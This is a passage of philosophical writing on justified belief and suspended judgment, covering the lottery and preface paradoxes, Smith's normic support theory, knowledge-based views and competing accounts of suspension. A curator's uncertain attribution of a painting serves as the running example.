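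However, as Smith points out in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, Leitgeb's theory assesses justification relative to a question. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win or lose, information about ticket 2 is irrelevant, and the belief that ticket 1 will lose is stable. The curator's 70% is stable too if the question is only whether the painter made the picture. But suppose she asks both who made it and in which decade, with the same chances as before. If she learned that it was made either by the painter in his least likely decade (18%) or by a pupil (30%), the probability that the painter made it would fall to 18/48, or 37.5%, so the attribution isn't stable relative to this question. Like the guessing view, stability theory can't determine what she should believe without an account of which question matters.

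### The unidentified bus

Another response is that the first principle is wrong because it ignores the *kind* of evidence a person has. A well-known legal example supports this. A bus forces a driver off the road at night, and she can't tell whose bus it was. She sues the company that runs 90% of the buses on that road, with no other evidence against it. A 90% probability should easily meet the civil standard of proof, but most people think she should lose, and courts are reluctant to find for claimants on evidence like this. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case in which the defendant had the only licence to run a bus route on the street. The court accepted that the mathematical chances somewhat favoured the driver's claim, but ruled against her.

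Now suppose that two companies, only one of which has blue buses, run equal numbers of buses on the road, and an eyewitness says that the bus was blue. She identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time in those lighting conditions. The claim against the blue company is then 80% likely, less than 90%, but a court could well accept it. Feldman and Conee's standard for belief resembled the civil standard of proof, but even civil courts seem to require more than a probability above one half.

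The court's reluctance may have little to do with belief. If a share of the traffic were enough to win a case, the largest company would have to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, and its smaller rivals would escape liability for those accidents however carelessly they drove. But we also hesitate to blame people on statistics alone outside court. Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, adapts an example of L. Jonathan Cohen's in which 100 people attend a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. It is 99% likely that Joe, one of the 100, got in without paying. Yet it would seem wrong to tell his employer that he did, unless, say, a witness saw him climb the fence. Lara Buchak's case of a stolen phone prompts a similar reluctance.

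Accusing people also raises moral questions, so an example without an accusation is useful. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith adapts one from Dana Nelkin. A computer picks its background colour at random, and the colour is blue in all but one case in a million. Its owner switches it on and leaves the room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random process, walks in and sees a blue screen. If asked about the colour, Bruce can simply say that it's blue, while the owner should say that it's almost certainly blue but he hasn't looked. Bruce seems justified in believing that the screen is blue, and the owner doesn't. Yet the owner's evidence makes blue more likely, because the chance that Bruce is mistaken, through a hallucination or odd lighting for example, is surely greater than one in a million.

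One could reply that we have an unreasonable prejudice against statistics. Smith has another argument against lottery beliefs that doesn't depend on the comparison with perception. If a person has some justification for a belief, contrary evidence should have to overcome it before she is justified in believing the opposite. Suppose she believes, purely because of the odds, that ticket 5472 has lost a lottery with 10,000 tickets, and then overhears a stranger say that it won. The remark alone justifies her in believing that it won, as much as she would be justified in believing anything else the stranger says. Smith concludes that she had no justification for her original belief.

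This shows that the original belief is fragile, but a defender of the threshold view can reply that fragile beliefs can still be justified. Strangers rarely name a particular ticket unless they have heard the result, so the remark is strong evidence. It can outweigh a probability of 99.99% without showing that the probability gave the belief no support.

### Normic support

Smith thinks Bruce and the owner differ in what would need explaining if they were wrong. If the screen isn't blue, there must be some explanation of why it looked blue to Bruce, such as a hallucination. If the computer happened to pick the one red number, nothing would need explaining, because some number had to come up and each was equally likely.

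He calls the kind of support that Bruce's evidence provides *normic support*. A person's evidence normically supports a proposition if the proposition is true in all the most normal situations in which she would have that evidence. What is normal in this sense may be infrequent. Suppose roadworks have delayed Tim every day for months, but he would otherwise always be home by six. One can still say that he is normally home by six, because it is the delays that need explaining.

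On the normic theory, a belief is justified only if the evidence gives it this kind of support. The curator's evidence doesn't, because the pupils copied the painter so well that it would take no special explanation for one of them to have made the picture. Suppose she learned that the painter made 99 out of every 100 surviving pictures of this type. The attribution might become 99% likely, but it still wouldn't have any normic support. A bill of sale naming the painter would provide some, because if he didn't make the picture, someone must have forged the document or made a mistake.

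A small model shows how this kind of support combines. Suppose the curator has a bill of sale naming the painter and an inventory that places the picture in a duke's house. We can sort the situations in which she would have this evidence into four levels, with the most normal at level 0.

| Level | What happened | Did the painter make it? | Did it hang in the duke's house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unusual | Yes | Yes |
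| 1 | A clerk recorded the wrong house | Yes | No |
| 2 | Someone forged the bill of sale | No | Yes |
| 3 | Both the mistake and the forgery | No | No |

Philosophers call such a numbering a ranking function, after the ranking theory that Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s. The strength of support for a proposition is the lowest level at which it is false. The attribution is false only at levels 2 and 3, so its support is 2. The claim about the duke's house is false at levels 1 and 3, so its support is 1. Their conjunction is false at levels 1, 2 and 3, so its support is also 1.

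In general, if *s* is the strength of support, then

*s*(*p* and *q*) = the smaller of *s*(*p*) and *s*(*q*).

A conjunction is false whenever any of its parts is false, so the most normal way for it to be false is the most normal way for one of its parts to be false. The conjunction is therefore as well supported as its weakest part, however many parts it has. But its probability usually falls as we add uncertain claims.

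In a fair lottery, each ticket wins in some situation at level 0, so the claim that ticket 1 will lose has a support of 0. Adding tickets makes this claim more probable, but it only adds situations at level 0. Even with a million tickets, nobody has any normic support for believing that a particular ticket will lose. The first principle is therefore false, and the lottery paradox doesn't arise.

The theory also explains why a less probable belief can be the justified one. In another of Smith's examples, Bob has a ticket in a local lottery with a hundred tickets and one in a national lottery with a million. He has heard the announcer read out someone else's number in the televised local draw, but he hasn't heard the national result. He can justifiably throw away the local ticket but not the national one, even though the national ticket is more likely to have lost, given that the announcer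 could have misread the number. This is because an announcer's mistake would need explaining, while a win in the national lottery would not.

If the normic theory is right, it is misleading to call the curator partly justified in believing the attribution. The attribution is true in some of the most normal situations and false in others, so it and its negation each have support 0. She has a reason to think that the attribution is *probable*, but no degree of justification for believing it. She also isn't more justified in believing it than in denying it, though it seemed natural to say she was.

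### When risks accumulate

Closure is much harder to accept in the preface paradox. If the curator has carefully checked every claim in her catalogue, any error would need explaining, so the whole catalogue has normic support even though the chance that every claim is true is only 13%. Under the normic theory, she may believe that the catalogue contains no errors, but she may not believe an individual attribution that is 70% likely.

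The chances can be far lower than 13%. Smith imagines inviting fifty guests to a dinner party. They all accept, and each is 90% likely to come. If one didn't come, there would have to be some reason, such as an illness or a car accident. So the host has normic support for believing that every guest will come. But if the guests' chances are independent, the probability that they all will is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in two hundred. The host would be reckless to bet at even money that everyone will come, and it seems odd to say that he may still believe it.

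Smith considers adding a probability requirement to avoid this result. The table compares the threshold view, the normic theory and a combination of the two.

| Proposition | Probability | May she believe it with a 95% threshold? | May she believe it with normic support alone? | May she believe it if she needs both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painter made the picture | 70% | No | No | No |
| Ticket 1 will lose | 99% | Yes | No | No |
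| One of the catalogue's claims | 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The catalogue contains no errors | 13% | No | Yes | No |

The combined view gives up closure, since the curator is allowed to believe every claim in the catalogue but not that it contains no errors. But her beliefs will still be consistent with one another, because every proposition with normic support is true in the most normal situations. She also won't believe that the catalogue contains an error, however likely that is, because this has no normic support. Smith finds the view attractive but inelegant, and in later work he defends closure. The inelegance seems worth accepting to avoid believing something that is almost certainly false.

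Neither version explains why normic support should matter to someone who wants to believe truths and avoid errors. A million lottery beliefs would contain fewer errors than a million beliefs about who will turn up to dinner. Smith answers that a believer with normic support can blame any error on unusual circumstances, while someone who relies only on the odds has to take responsibility for it. But if the goal is accuracy, it isn't clear why an excuse for one's errors should make up for having more of them.

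Random patterns are another difficulty. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith asks whether someone who is about to flip 100 fair coins is permitted to believe that they won't all land heads. Every sequence is equally likely, and if they are also equally normal, she is not permitted to believe this. Yet the chance of all heads is less than one in a trillion trillion, and few people would suspend judgment about it. Smith says that the puzzle has no obvious solution and that every theory of justification will have to address it.

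### One mistake somewhere

Some people have good evidence that one of their beliefs is false without knowing which. In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant describe an eye exam in which each letter looks perfectly clear to the patient. Afterwards the doctor tells her that she made only one mistake. It seems she may believe the doctor and still believe each of her answers. But these beliefs are inconsistent, and on the normic theory inconsistent beliefs can't all be justified.

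Suppose there were a hundred letters and misreading any one would have been as abnormal as misreading any other. Once the patient accepts the doctor's report, every situation that fits her evidence contains exactly one mistake. For each letter, the most normal of these situations include one in which she misread it. None of her answers has normic support any longer, so she is in the same position as someone with a hundred lottery tickets.

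Smith replies that in real cases some beliefs have better support than others. Suppose you tell an expert on primates three things about them, one you read in an encyclopedia, one you read in a newspaper and one you heard in conversation. She says that something you said is wrong, but someone calls her away before she can say what. You could reasonably keep the first two beliefs and drop the third. Smith's general principle is that learning that at least one of several propositions is false removes your justification only for the least justified of them. If they were all equally justified, you lose your justification for all of them. He thinks this is sometimes the right result. If you learn that one of the identical cereal boxes on a supermarket shelf is empty, you should stop believing of any particular box that it contains cereal.

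Littlejohn and Dutant find the result too sceptical. They imagine a judge who learns from a reliable informant that she has convicted exactly one innocent person in her career. If this removed her justification for believing that each of the others was guilty, it seems she would have to release them all. Smith can reply that a real judge would have better evidence in some cases than in others, so she would lose only some of her justified beliefs. But she may be unable to tell which ones, and Littlejohn and Dutant think justification shouldn't depend on differences that a person can't detect.

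Smith later concedes that it can be rational to keep inconsistent beliefs. In his example, Anita answers a hundred quiz questions with confidence and then learns that she got exactly one wrong. She can't quickly work out which answers have lost their justification. If she gave up all of them, or a random selection, she would almost certainly abandon beliefs that were still justified. So the rational thing is to keep them all, even though some are no longer justified.

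This is plausible when Anita needs more time to think. It is less plausible if all her answers have the same support, because then she can't work out which to drop, however long she thinks. The normic theory implies that she has lost her justification for all of them, although each is still 99% likely to be correct. Littlejohn (2024) argues instead, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions that one knows to be inconsistent.

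### Does justified belief require knowledge?

Philosophers widely agree that nobody knows from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. Jonathan Sutton holds that justified belief is knowledge, and uses this to explain why the belief that a ticket will lose isn't justified. Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn have defended similar views. A newspaper reader can know that a team lost, even though newspapers print mistakes more often than a given ticket wins a large lottery. If justified belief is knowledge, whatever explains why the reader knows and the ticket holder doesn't also explains why only the reader's belief is justified.

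The main objection is that justified beliefs can be false. Suppose the curator has a bill of sale that looks perfectly genuine but is forged, and a pupil made the picture. She believes the attribution for the same reasons as another curator whose bill of sale is genuine, and she has been just as careful. On Sutton's view, only the other curator's belief is justified. Williamson would say that the first curator's belief is excused but not justified. In *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, Littlejohn (2018) describes a broader disagreement behind this. Subjectivists think that the norms for belief concern only how a person's beliefs relate to the rest of her mental life, while objectivists deny this. Most epistemologists would call the first curator justified, and it is hard to see what she could have done better.

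A weaker view, versions of which Alexander Bird and Jonathan Ichikawa defend, requires only that a justified belief be a *candidate* for knowledge. The curator with the forged bill of sale meets this requirement, because someone with the same evidence and a genuine bill could have known who made the picture. The ticket holder doesn't meet it, because the odds alone can't give her knowledge that her ticket will lose, even if the lottery is fair and the ticket does lose. In *Knowledge, Justification and Normative Coincidence*, Smith draws a similar connection, suggesting that aiming for knowledge and aiming for justification are the same activity.

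Littlejohn and Julien Dutant have also developed a view on which a person is justified in believing something if she is probably in a position to know it. Ticket 1 is 99% likely to lose, but it is very unlikely that anyone can know this from the odds, so believing it is unjustified on this view. In the eye exam, each of the patient's answers probably still amounts to knowledge, so she may keep them all and believe the doctor too. Closure fails on this view, because she certainly doesn't know that all her answers are right and that one of them is wrong.

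It also rules out an odd belief that the normic theory may allow. Suppose a wall looks red to someone, but part of her evidence is that she doesn't know that it is red. Littlejohn and Dutant see nothing in the normic theory that stops her from justifiably believing that the wall is red *and* that she doesn't know it is. Nobody could know both, because knowing that the wall is red would make the second false.

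However, the probable-knowledge view is only as clear as our judgments about knowledge. According to Robert Nozick, you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. As Smith points out, Anita fails this test if she keeps all her answers, since she would still have believed any one of them had it been false. So on Nozick's account she doesn't know any of them, and by the probable-knowledge view she should give them all up. Smith himself rejects Nozick's condition, but we would have to settle whether he is right before applying the view.

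The sceptical results about lotteries and the verdict on the curator don't depend on any one of these theories. Her evidence gives the attribution no normic support, and nobody could know from it that the painter made the picture. The probability it gives the attribution is also below a 95% threshold. But the theories differ on what more she would need. On the threshold view, any evidence will do if it raises the probability enough. On the normic and knowledge-based views, she needs evidence of a different kind. Suppose next week's tests find a pigment that the painter used much more often than his pupils did. That might raise the probability to 99%, but if a pupil had used the pigment here, that would need no special explanation. If the tests instead found a fingerprint in the original paint that matched the painter's, anyone who thought a pupil made the picture would have to explain how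 it got there.

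## What suspended judgment is

If 70% is too little for belief, the obvious advice to the curator is to suspend judgment until the laboratory reports its results. Philosophers disagree about what that involves. She may only need to think about the question without coming to believe either answer. Or suspending judgment may be a distinct attitude, so that someone who suspends does have a view of the matter, though a neutral one.

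### Considering a question without reaching a belief

On the simplest account, a person suspends judgment about a question when she has considered it and believes neither answer. This rules out rocks and people who have never heard of the painter, but Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that it still counts some people who haven't suspended judgment.

Friedman describes people who have considered a question and believe neither answer, but don't seem to be suspending judgment about it. She asks her readers whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees at once that he has no evidence either way and suspends judgment. Another, who knows a little about Friedman, starts to think about what might be relevant, but drops the question when the plumber arrives to fix his shower. While he is explaining the leak, he doesn't seem to be suspending judgment,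 because he just stopped thinking about the question. The same is true of someone who is two minutes into thinking a question through, and of someone who considered a question five years ago and can no longer understand it. Friedman also doubts that a person has to consider a question to suspend judgment about it. In principle, brain surgery or a blow to the head could make a person agnostic about something she had never thought about.

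Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, defends an improved version of the simple account. He points out that the man with the leaky shower hasn't *finished* considering the question, just as a cook who leaves the stove to answer the door has stopped cooking but hasn't finished. In the forgetting case, the person's lack of belief no longer has anything to do with his having considered the question. Guilielmo therefore proposes that someone suspends judgment when she has completed her examination of a question, however brief, and it directly results in her having no belief, because she can't judge either way without being arbitrary. For example, a football fan watching a penalty considers whether the player will score and can't tell. According to Guilielmo, this is enough for the fan to suspend judgment, and he needn't also commit himself to being neutral.

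This handles the interrupted and forgetful thinkers well. It also implies that a blow to the head can't make anyone agnostic, though few people will have firm opinions about that case. Friedman's cases are harder for it, because they involve people who suspend judgment for unusual reasons or continue to suspend after their reasons have gone. In one, a man has long been agnostic about whether there are Martians because he thinks there is no way to find out. When NASA announces that it has found some, he may admit that he now has good reason to believe in them but still be slow to change his mind. Friedman infers that whatever makes him agnostic now must have been there all along, separately from his reasons, and she thinks it is an attitude.

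Guilielmo could say that an inability to judge was there all along, since he counts excessive caution among the things that can prevent a judgment. This is harder to say about a fan who suspends judgment about whether his team will win because he thinks doing so brings good luck. If he succeeds in suspending judgment, which Friedman finds at least plausible, he is able to judge but prefers not to. The curator is in a similar position, since siding with the painter at 70% would hardly be arbitrary. If she holds back, it is because she thinks it is too early to judge.

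But choosing not to believe isn't enough for suspending judgment either. Friedman imagines someone who refuses to believe anything about spiders' eyesight because he is too afraid of spiders to think about them. He is avoiding the question, whereas a religious agnostic has a position on whether God exists. Guilielmo disagrees about the agnostic, and argues from Pascal's wager that there is no third position, because a person must bet either on God or against him, so in practice the agnostic ends up with the atheist. This doesn't seem to follow. The curator must either send her entry to the printer or keep it back, whether or not she has a neutral attitude to the attribution.

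Guilielmo's view has some historical support. Ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics tried to bring about suspension by opposing every argument with an equally strong one for the other side, and Descartes tried to doubt whatever he could. Freitag and Zinke (2026), in *Suspension and Scepticism*, argue that both methods aim only at refraining from belief and disbelief, not at a special neutral attitude. If so, a thin notion of suspension has been enough for some of the most famous arguments in epistemology. People who call themselves agnostics today may still usually mean more than this.

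### Whether suspension is a middling credence

The curator's credence of 0.7 is already an attitude that is neither belief nor disbelief. If suspending judgment just is having a middling credence, she needs no further attitude to suspend judgment. This account also explains why people who have never considered the question don't suspend judgment about it, since they have no credence in the attribution at all.

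The middling range has to include credences other than 0.5. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio 2022) describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. Someone with a ticket should be very slightly more than 50% confident that it will win, but she should surely suspend judgment about whether it will. The threshold view allows for this because its range for suspension extends equally far above and below 0.5.

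In another paper from 2013, Friedman argues that no such range is wide enough. Consider ten independent propositions about which you have no evidence, and suppose that you have a credence of 1/2 in each. You may suspend judgment about each of them. It seems that you may also suspend judgment about whether they are *all* true, since you have no evidence about that either. But your credence that they are all true should be

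(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1024,

or about 0.1%. Your credence that at least one is true should be 1023/1024, or about 99.9%, and it seems you may suspend judgment about that too. With twenty propositions, the credence that they are all true is less than one in a million. The only range that is wide enough for any number of propositions includes every credence except 0 and 1.

Del Rio agrees, and supports the argument with an urn example. You know only that the urn contains at least one marble and that every marble is red or blue. You may suspend judgment about whether any given marble is blue, whether they all are, and whether at least one is.

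The argument needs independent propositions whose conjunction you may still suspend judgment about, and these are hard to find. Ten tosses of a fair coin are independent, but most people would disbelieve that all ten will land heads. It seems reasonable to have no view about whether all the marbles in the urn are blue, but their colours don't seem independent. If the first nine of ten marbles were blue, you would expect the last to be blue too. Someone might think there is a 1/4 chance that whoever filled the urn used only blue marbles, and the same chance that they used only red ones. Her credence that all the marbles are blue would then never fall below 1/4, however many there were, so a fixed range could include it.

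Lotteries are a problem for the account even without any assumption about independence. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh thinks that someone can reasonably suspend judgment about whether her ticket will win, even if her credence that it will is extremely low. A defender of the threshold view will say that she should believe it will lose. But anyone who thinks, as the normic theory implies, that the odds alone can't justify this belief should agree with Raleigh that suspension is compatible with a credence as close to 0 as we like.

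### Whether belief could be certainty

If suspension includes every credence between 0 and 1, belief has to be credence 1. Some philosophers accept this, and Friedman has a separate argument against them, in which you have no evidence about the length of a certain table. The table might have any of uncountably many exact lengths, and probability theory doesn't allow them all to have a credence above 0, because the total would be greater than 1. So your credence in some of them must be 0. But you may always suspend judgment about a proposition when you have no evidence about it. So you may suspend judgment about a proposition in which your credence must be 0, and suspension isn't limited to credences between 0 and 1.

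*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio 2022) gives defenders of this view two replies. The first is that probability theory requires you to give *some* lengths a credence of 0, but doesn't determine which. Your evidence permits a positive credence in any particular length, as long as you adjust your credences in the others. If you do have a credence of 0 in a length of exactly two metres, your other credences require it, whereas your lack of evidence permitted you to suspend judgment.

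The other reply is that people can lack evidence in different ways. Philo finds a ticket and has no idea what it is for or whether it could win anything. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. Neither has any evidence that favours their own ticket, but Sophie knows a good deal about her chances. Philo may plausibly suspend judgment, but it is much less plausible that Sophie may do so while being as confident as anyone could be that her ticket will lose, and the table is like Sophie's lottery.

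Both replies seem right, but del Rio doesn't accept the view he is defending. If belief is credence 1, nobody can be more confident of one belief than of another, or lose a little confidence in something and still believe it. Describing such differences and changes is among the usual reasons for talking about credences. The view also conflicts with the principle that people should match their credences to known objective chances. According to some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a computer on a desk has a tiny chance of falling through it. If so, nobody should be certain that the computer will stay there, but we can surely believe that it will.

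Daniel Greco responds that certainty depends on context. He is ordinarily certain that the time is what his computer shows, but he wouldn't be if someone offered him a penny to bet his life on it. Del Rio replies that he would still believe that it is 5:26 but would refuse the bet. Ganson's account of the travellers raised the same problem, because people often seem to keep a belief that they no longer want to risk much on.

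Some philosophers represent a person's confidence by a set of probability functions, so that her credence in a proposition may be a range, such as 25% to 75%, instead of a single number. Perhaps suspending judgment means having a wide range. Del Rio argues that the range must then go all the way to 0 or 1. Suppose that the range for "all the marbles are blue" had a lower limit of 0.0001. If each marble independently has a probability of 1/2 of being blue, the probability that fourteen marbles are all blue is about 0.00006, which is below that limit.

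For the same reason, the range for "at least one marble is blue" must go up to 1. Now suppose you believe that a book on your desk will still be there in a second. You aren't quite certain of this, but you are more confident of it than of the claim about the marbles. The usual rule is that you are more confident of one claim than of another only if no function in your set gives the second a higher probability. Since the range for the marbles goes up to 1, some of your functions give the claim about the marbles a higher probability than the claim about the book. By this rule, you aren't more confident about the book, which is absurd. Del Rio admits that someone might find a better rule, but anyone who reduces suspension to ranges needs one.

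### Uncertainty about how to reason

Brössel and Eder, in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, try to answer del Rio by looking at where a person's credence comes from. They compare a thinker to a layperson with several expert advisers. The thinker has various ways of reasoning from her evidence, each of which yields a credence, and she weights each way by how accurate it has been. Her overall credence is the weighted average. Belief requires every way of reasoning with any weight to yield a high credence, say 90% or more, and disbelief requires them all to yield 10% or less. She suspends judgment *strongly* if they all yield something in between, and *weakly* if some yield a high credence and others a low one.

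Suppose that the urn contains ten marbles and she gives equal weight to three ways of reasoning about it.

| Way of reasoning | All are blue | The first is blue | At least one is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The urn is 95% likely to be all blue, and otherwise all red | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The urn is 95% likely to be all red, and otherwise all blue | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The colours are like ten coin tosses | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
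| Overall credence | 33% | 50% | 67% |

She weakly suspends judgment about all three claims, because for each of them one way of reasoning supports at least 90% confidence and another supports at most 10%. She is still more confident that at least one marble is blue than that they all are. The account also explains why coins seem different. With a fair coin, everything she trusts supports 50% confidence in heads on each toss and 0.1% confidence in ten heads in a row, so she strongly suspends judgment about each toss and disbelieves that all ten will land heads.

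This improves on a fixed range, but it means that a way of reasoning she hardly trusts can make her suspend judgment. Suppose one with a weight of 99% recommends a credence of 99.9% in some claim, and another with a weight of 1% recommends 5%. Her overall credence is about 99%, but she suspends judgment. Yet she may believe another claim for which they both recommend 91%. Brössel and Eder accept that a person may believe one thing and not another of which she is more confident, though del Rio thinks that we are always more confident of what we believe than of what we suspend judgment about. They can reply that a way of reasoning gets no weight unless she expects it to improve her credences. But much depends on the exact rule for setting weights, which they leave to other work.

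### Accounts on which suspending is an attitude of its own

Friedman's own account starts from grammar. We say that people suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain or about *who* broke the vase, but not *that* it will rain. Friedman (2017) concludes in *Why Suspend Judging?* that suspension is an attitude to a question, and that a person has it exactly when she is inquiring into that question. She need not be actively gathering evidence, but she must aim to find the answer. This explains why anyone would suspend judgment. Weak evidence gives the curator a reason not to believe the attribution, but it doesn't explain why she should take up a further attitude. She has a reason to do that if she wants to find out whether the attribution is correct.

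The account fits badly with what Friedman said in 2013. A person who is two minutes into thinking about a question is presumably inquiring into it, so he must be suspending judgment, but she had used him as an example of someone who isn't. Guilielmo reports that she has since distinguished an earlier stage, in which people search their memory for an answer. They open an inquiry and suspend judgment only if they don't find one. That may explain the case of the man with the plumber, but it doesn't help with people who regard a question as hopeless. Someone may be agnostic about whether the number of ducks is even and have no intention of finding out. Friedman could say that this person would still notice an answer if one turned up, but that hardly counts as inquiring. Masny (2020) criticises Friedman's account and proposes instead that someone who suspends judgment believes that she is neutral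 and intends to reach a judgment, but the duck case seems to be a problem for this proposal too.

Raleigh thinks that suspending judgment involves believing that one can't yet tell, on one's evidence, which answer is right. The person must also believe neither answer, and her reason for believing neither must be that she can't yet tell. If the thought that she can't tell gives her such a headache that she forgets the question, she isn't suspending judgment. Raleigh's main argument is that evidence can make suspending judgment rational or irrational. Evidence shows how things are, so we would expect it to bear on attitudes that represent things as being a certain way, such as beliefs, and not on hopes or wishes. If suspending judgment didn't represent things as being a certain way, it would be mysterious why evidence mattered to it.

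Friedman could answer that evidence seems to matter to wondering as well. Something is wrong with a person who wonders whether it is raining while she watches the rain fall. So Raleigh's argument doesn't show that suspension must contain a belief, though his account explains more simply why evidence matters to suspension.

One objection to Raleigh's account is that it makes suspension too sophisticated for small children and animals, who may have no thoughts about their evidence. He replies that we might call a dog hesitant but wouldn't call it agnostic, which seems fair. On his account, though, nobody can suspend judgment both about a question and about whether she can yet tell the answer, which is more awkward. Suppose the curator doesn't know whether 70% is enough for belief. If she has no belief about whether she can tell who made the picture, then according to Raleigh she isn't suspending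 judgment about who made it. Yet people who are undecided about how much evidence belief needs seem to suspend judgment about both. Raleigh leaves open that a fairly high credence that one can't tell might be enough for suspension, but the curator may not have that either.

On Verena Wagner's account, which Guilielmo quotes, an agnostic is undecided and committed to her own indecision. Her indecision means she has no belief, and her commitment distinguishes her from someone who hasn't got round to deciding. This describes a religious agnostic well, since she will defend being undecided if challenged. Brössel and Eder object that the account makes it hard to say when suspension is rational. Beliefs and credences have established standards, but it isn't clear which standards apply to endorsing one's own indecision. Wagner would have to supply some, and they would have to exclude the man who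 is afraid of spiders, who may be content to have no opinion about their eyesight.

### Believing and suspending at once

The simple account and Raleigh's both imply that nobody can suspend judgment about something she believes. Friedman disagrees. People have contradictory beliefs without noticing, and she sees no reason why a belief couldn't conflict with a suspension of judgment in the same way, though this would be irrational. Raleigh thinks a person who believes an answer has failed to suspend judgment, however sincerely she says she is keeping an open mind.

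Friedman's view has difficulty explaining why it is irrational to believe something while suspending judgment about it. If someone offers you a large reward for finding out whether today is Tuesday, it is sensible to check, even if you already justifiably believe that it is. If checking counts as inquiring, her 2017 account implies that you are suspending judgment about whether it is Tuesday while believing that it is, yet you don't seem irrational. It is more natural to say that you can inquire into something without suspending judgment about it.

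Flamini (2024) argues that one thing we call suspending judgment, suspending *acceptance*, is compatible with belief. To accept a claim, in this sense, is to rely on it for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. If the tests found the painter's fingerprint, the curator might be convinced but still stop relying on the attribution while outside experts reviewed it. That would be reasonable, and people might well call it suspending judgment. But it is a decision about what to rely on, so it doesn't show that she could be neutral about something she believes.

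People often say "I think" to report a state weaker than outright belief. Friedman allows that a person who suspends judgment may favour one side, as long as she hasn't decided which is true. So the curator can say that she thinks the picture is his and that she is suspending judgment until the tests are done. Belief and suspension are therefore compatible if "belief" means only this weak state, but probably not if it means outright belief.

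### What each account implies at 70%

Suppose the curator has read the file, has a credence of 0.7 in the attribution and doesn't believe it outright. She is waiting for the laboratory's results.

| Account of suspension | Is she suspending judgment? |
|---|---|
| She has considered the question and believes neither answer | Yes |
| She is unable to judge (Guilielmo) | Only if it would be arbitrary to come down on either side |
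| She has a middling credence | Yes, if the middling range includes 70% |
| She has any credence between 0 and 1 | Yes, and she would be at 99% too |
| Her ways of reasoning all recommend middling credences, or conflict (Brössel and Eder) | It depends on how she arrives at 70% |
| She is inquiring into the question (Friedman) | Yes |
| She believes that she can't yet tell (Raleigh) | Yes, if that is why she has no belief |
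| She is committed to her indecision (Wagner) | Only if her indecision is settled |

On Brössel and Eder's account, a person with a credence of 70% can have any of at least three attitudes. If every way of reasoning she trusts supports a credence of about 70%, she strongly suspends judgment. If she gives a weight of 13/18 to a way of reasoning that supports 95% and 5/18 to one that supports 5%, her overall credence is still 70%, but her suspension is weak because she doesn't know which to trust. If she instead gives 4/9 to one that supports 95% and 5/9 to one that supports 50%, her credence is again 70%, but she has what Brössel and Eder call a doubtful belief and isn't suspending judgment.

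Friedman's and Wagner's accounts treat the curator's wait for test results differently. For Friedman, she is suspending judgment because she still wants to find out. For Wagner, as Brössel and Eder describe her view, the indecision that makes someone agnostic marks the end of inquiry, so the curator may be merely undecided while she waits. If the laboratory lost the samples and she gave up on the question for good, she would stop suspending judgment on Friedman's account, but on Wagner's she might only then become agnostic.

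## When suspending judgment is the fitting response

If the curator may not yet believe the attribution, it seems she should suspend judgment. Whether she should depends partly on what suspending is. Murphy, in *Suspension-to-Suspension Justification Principles*, points out that people who identify suspending with having a middling credence or with inquiring have to judge it by the standards for credences or inquiry respectively. But nearly everyone agrees that evidence matters, and evidence can leave a question open by being evenly balanced or by favouring one answer too weakly.

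### Balanced and insufficient evidence

One could say that a person is justified in suspending judgment exactly when her evidence is equally weighty on both sides. Simion (2024), in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension*, thinks this runs together two conditions, and gives each its own principle:

- A person is justified in suspending *belief* in a proposition if and only if her evidence doesn't support it enough for a justified belief.
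- She is justified in being *neutral* about a proposition if and only if her evidence for it and against it is equally weighty.

Suspending belief, in this sense, only means not believing either answer outright, so a person can do it while being much more confident of one than the other. Being neutral means favouring neither answer, for instance by having a credence of 0.5.

If 70% is too little for belief, the curator may suspend belief in the attribution, but she shouldn't be neutral about it. She was right to be neutral on the day of delivery, when she knew only that one of two identical crates held the painter's own work. Now that she has read the inventory, she would be wrong to tell the director that a pupil is just as likely to have made the picture.

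The principle about belief needs an addition to cover when to suspend judgment. If the laboratory found a modern pigment, the curator's evidence wouldn't support the attribution enough for belief, but she should disbelieve it rather than suspend judgment. In *Evidentialism, Judgment, and Suspension*, McCain (2023) describes a version that avoids this problem, on which suspending judgment is justified when the evidence sufficiently supports neither the proposition nor its negation. McCain also doubts Feldman and Conee's view that only exactly balanced evidence justifies suspension. If a coin is infinitesimally more likely to land heads than tails, many people would think we should still suspend judgment about how it landed.

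Rosa (2019), in *Suspensão e Neutralidade Evidencial*, defends the stricter principle that suspending judgment is rational only if the evidence is neutral. Neutral evidence need not be exactly balanced, but not all evidence that is too weak for belief is neutral. Suppose belief needs 90% support. Evidence that makes a proposition 89% likely is too weak for belief, yet it would be odd to call it neutral. Rosa suggests that evidence might count as neutral between, say, 40% and 60%. Evidence between 60% and 90% would then be neither neutral nor sufficient for belief. The curator's 70% falls in this range, so neither belief nor suspension would be the right response to her evidence.

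Rosa's notion of suspension is close to Simion's notion of neutrality, and they agree that a person shouldn't be neutral at 70%. She can still have a credence of 0.7 without believing outright. Anyone who thinks she should take up a further attitude has to explain what it would add.

### Why suspend instead of just not believing?

Friedman holds that the reason to suspend judgment on weak evidence, and not merely to lack a belief, is that one wants to find out the answer. McGrath notes that this makes the justification for suspending depend on more than evidence, because people take up and give up goals according to the goals' value and chance of success. Someone might give up the goal of running a marathon after realising there isn't enough time to train. Likewise, if suspending judgment is having the goal of knowing the answer, a person who can't find out whether the number of ducks is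 even, and doesn't care, has no good reason to suspend judgment about it. Yet Feldman and Conee used the duck question as their example of evidence that fits suspension.

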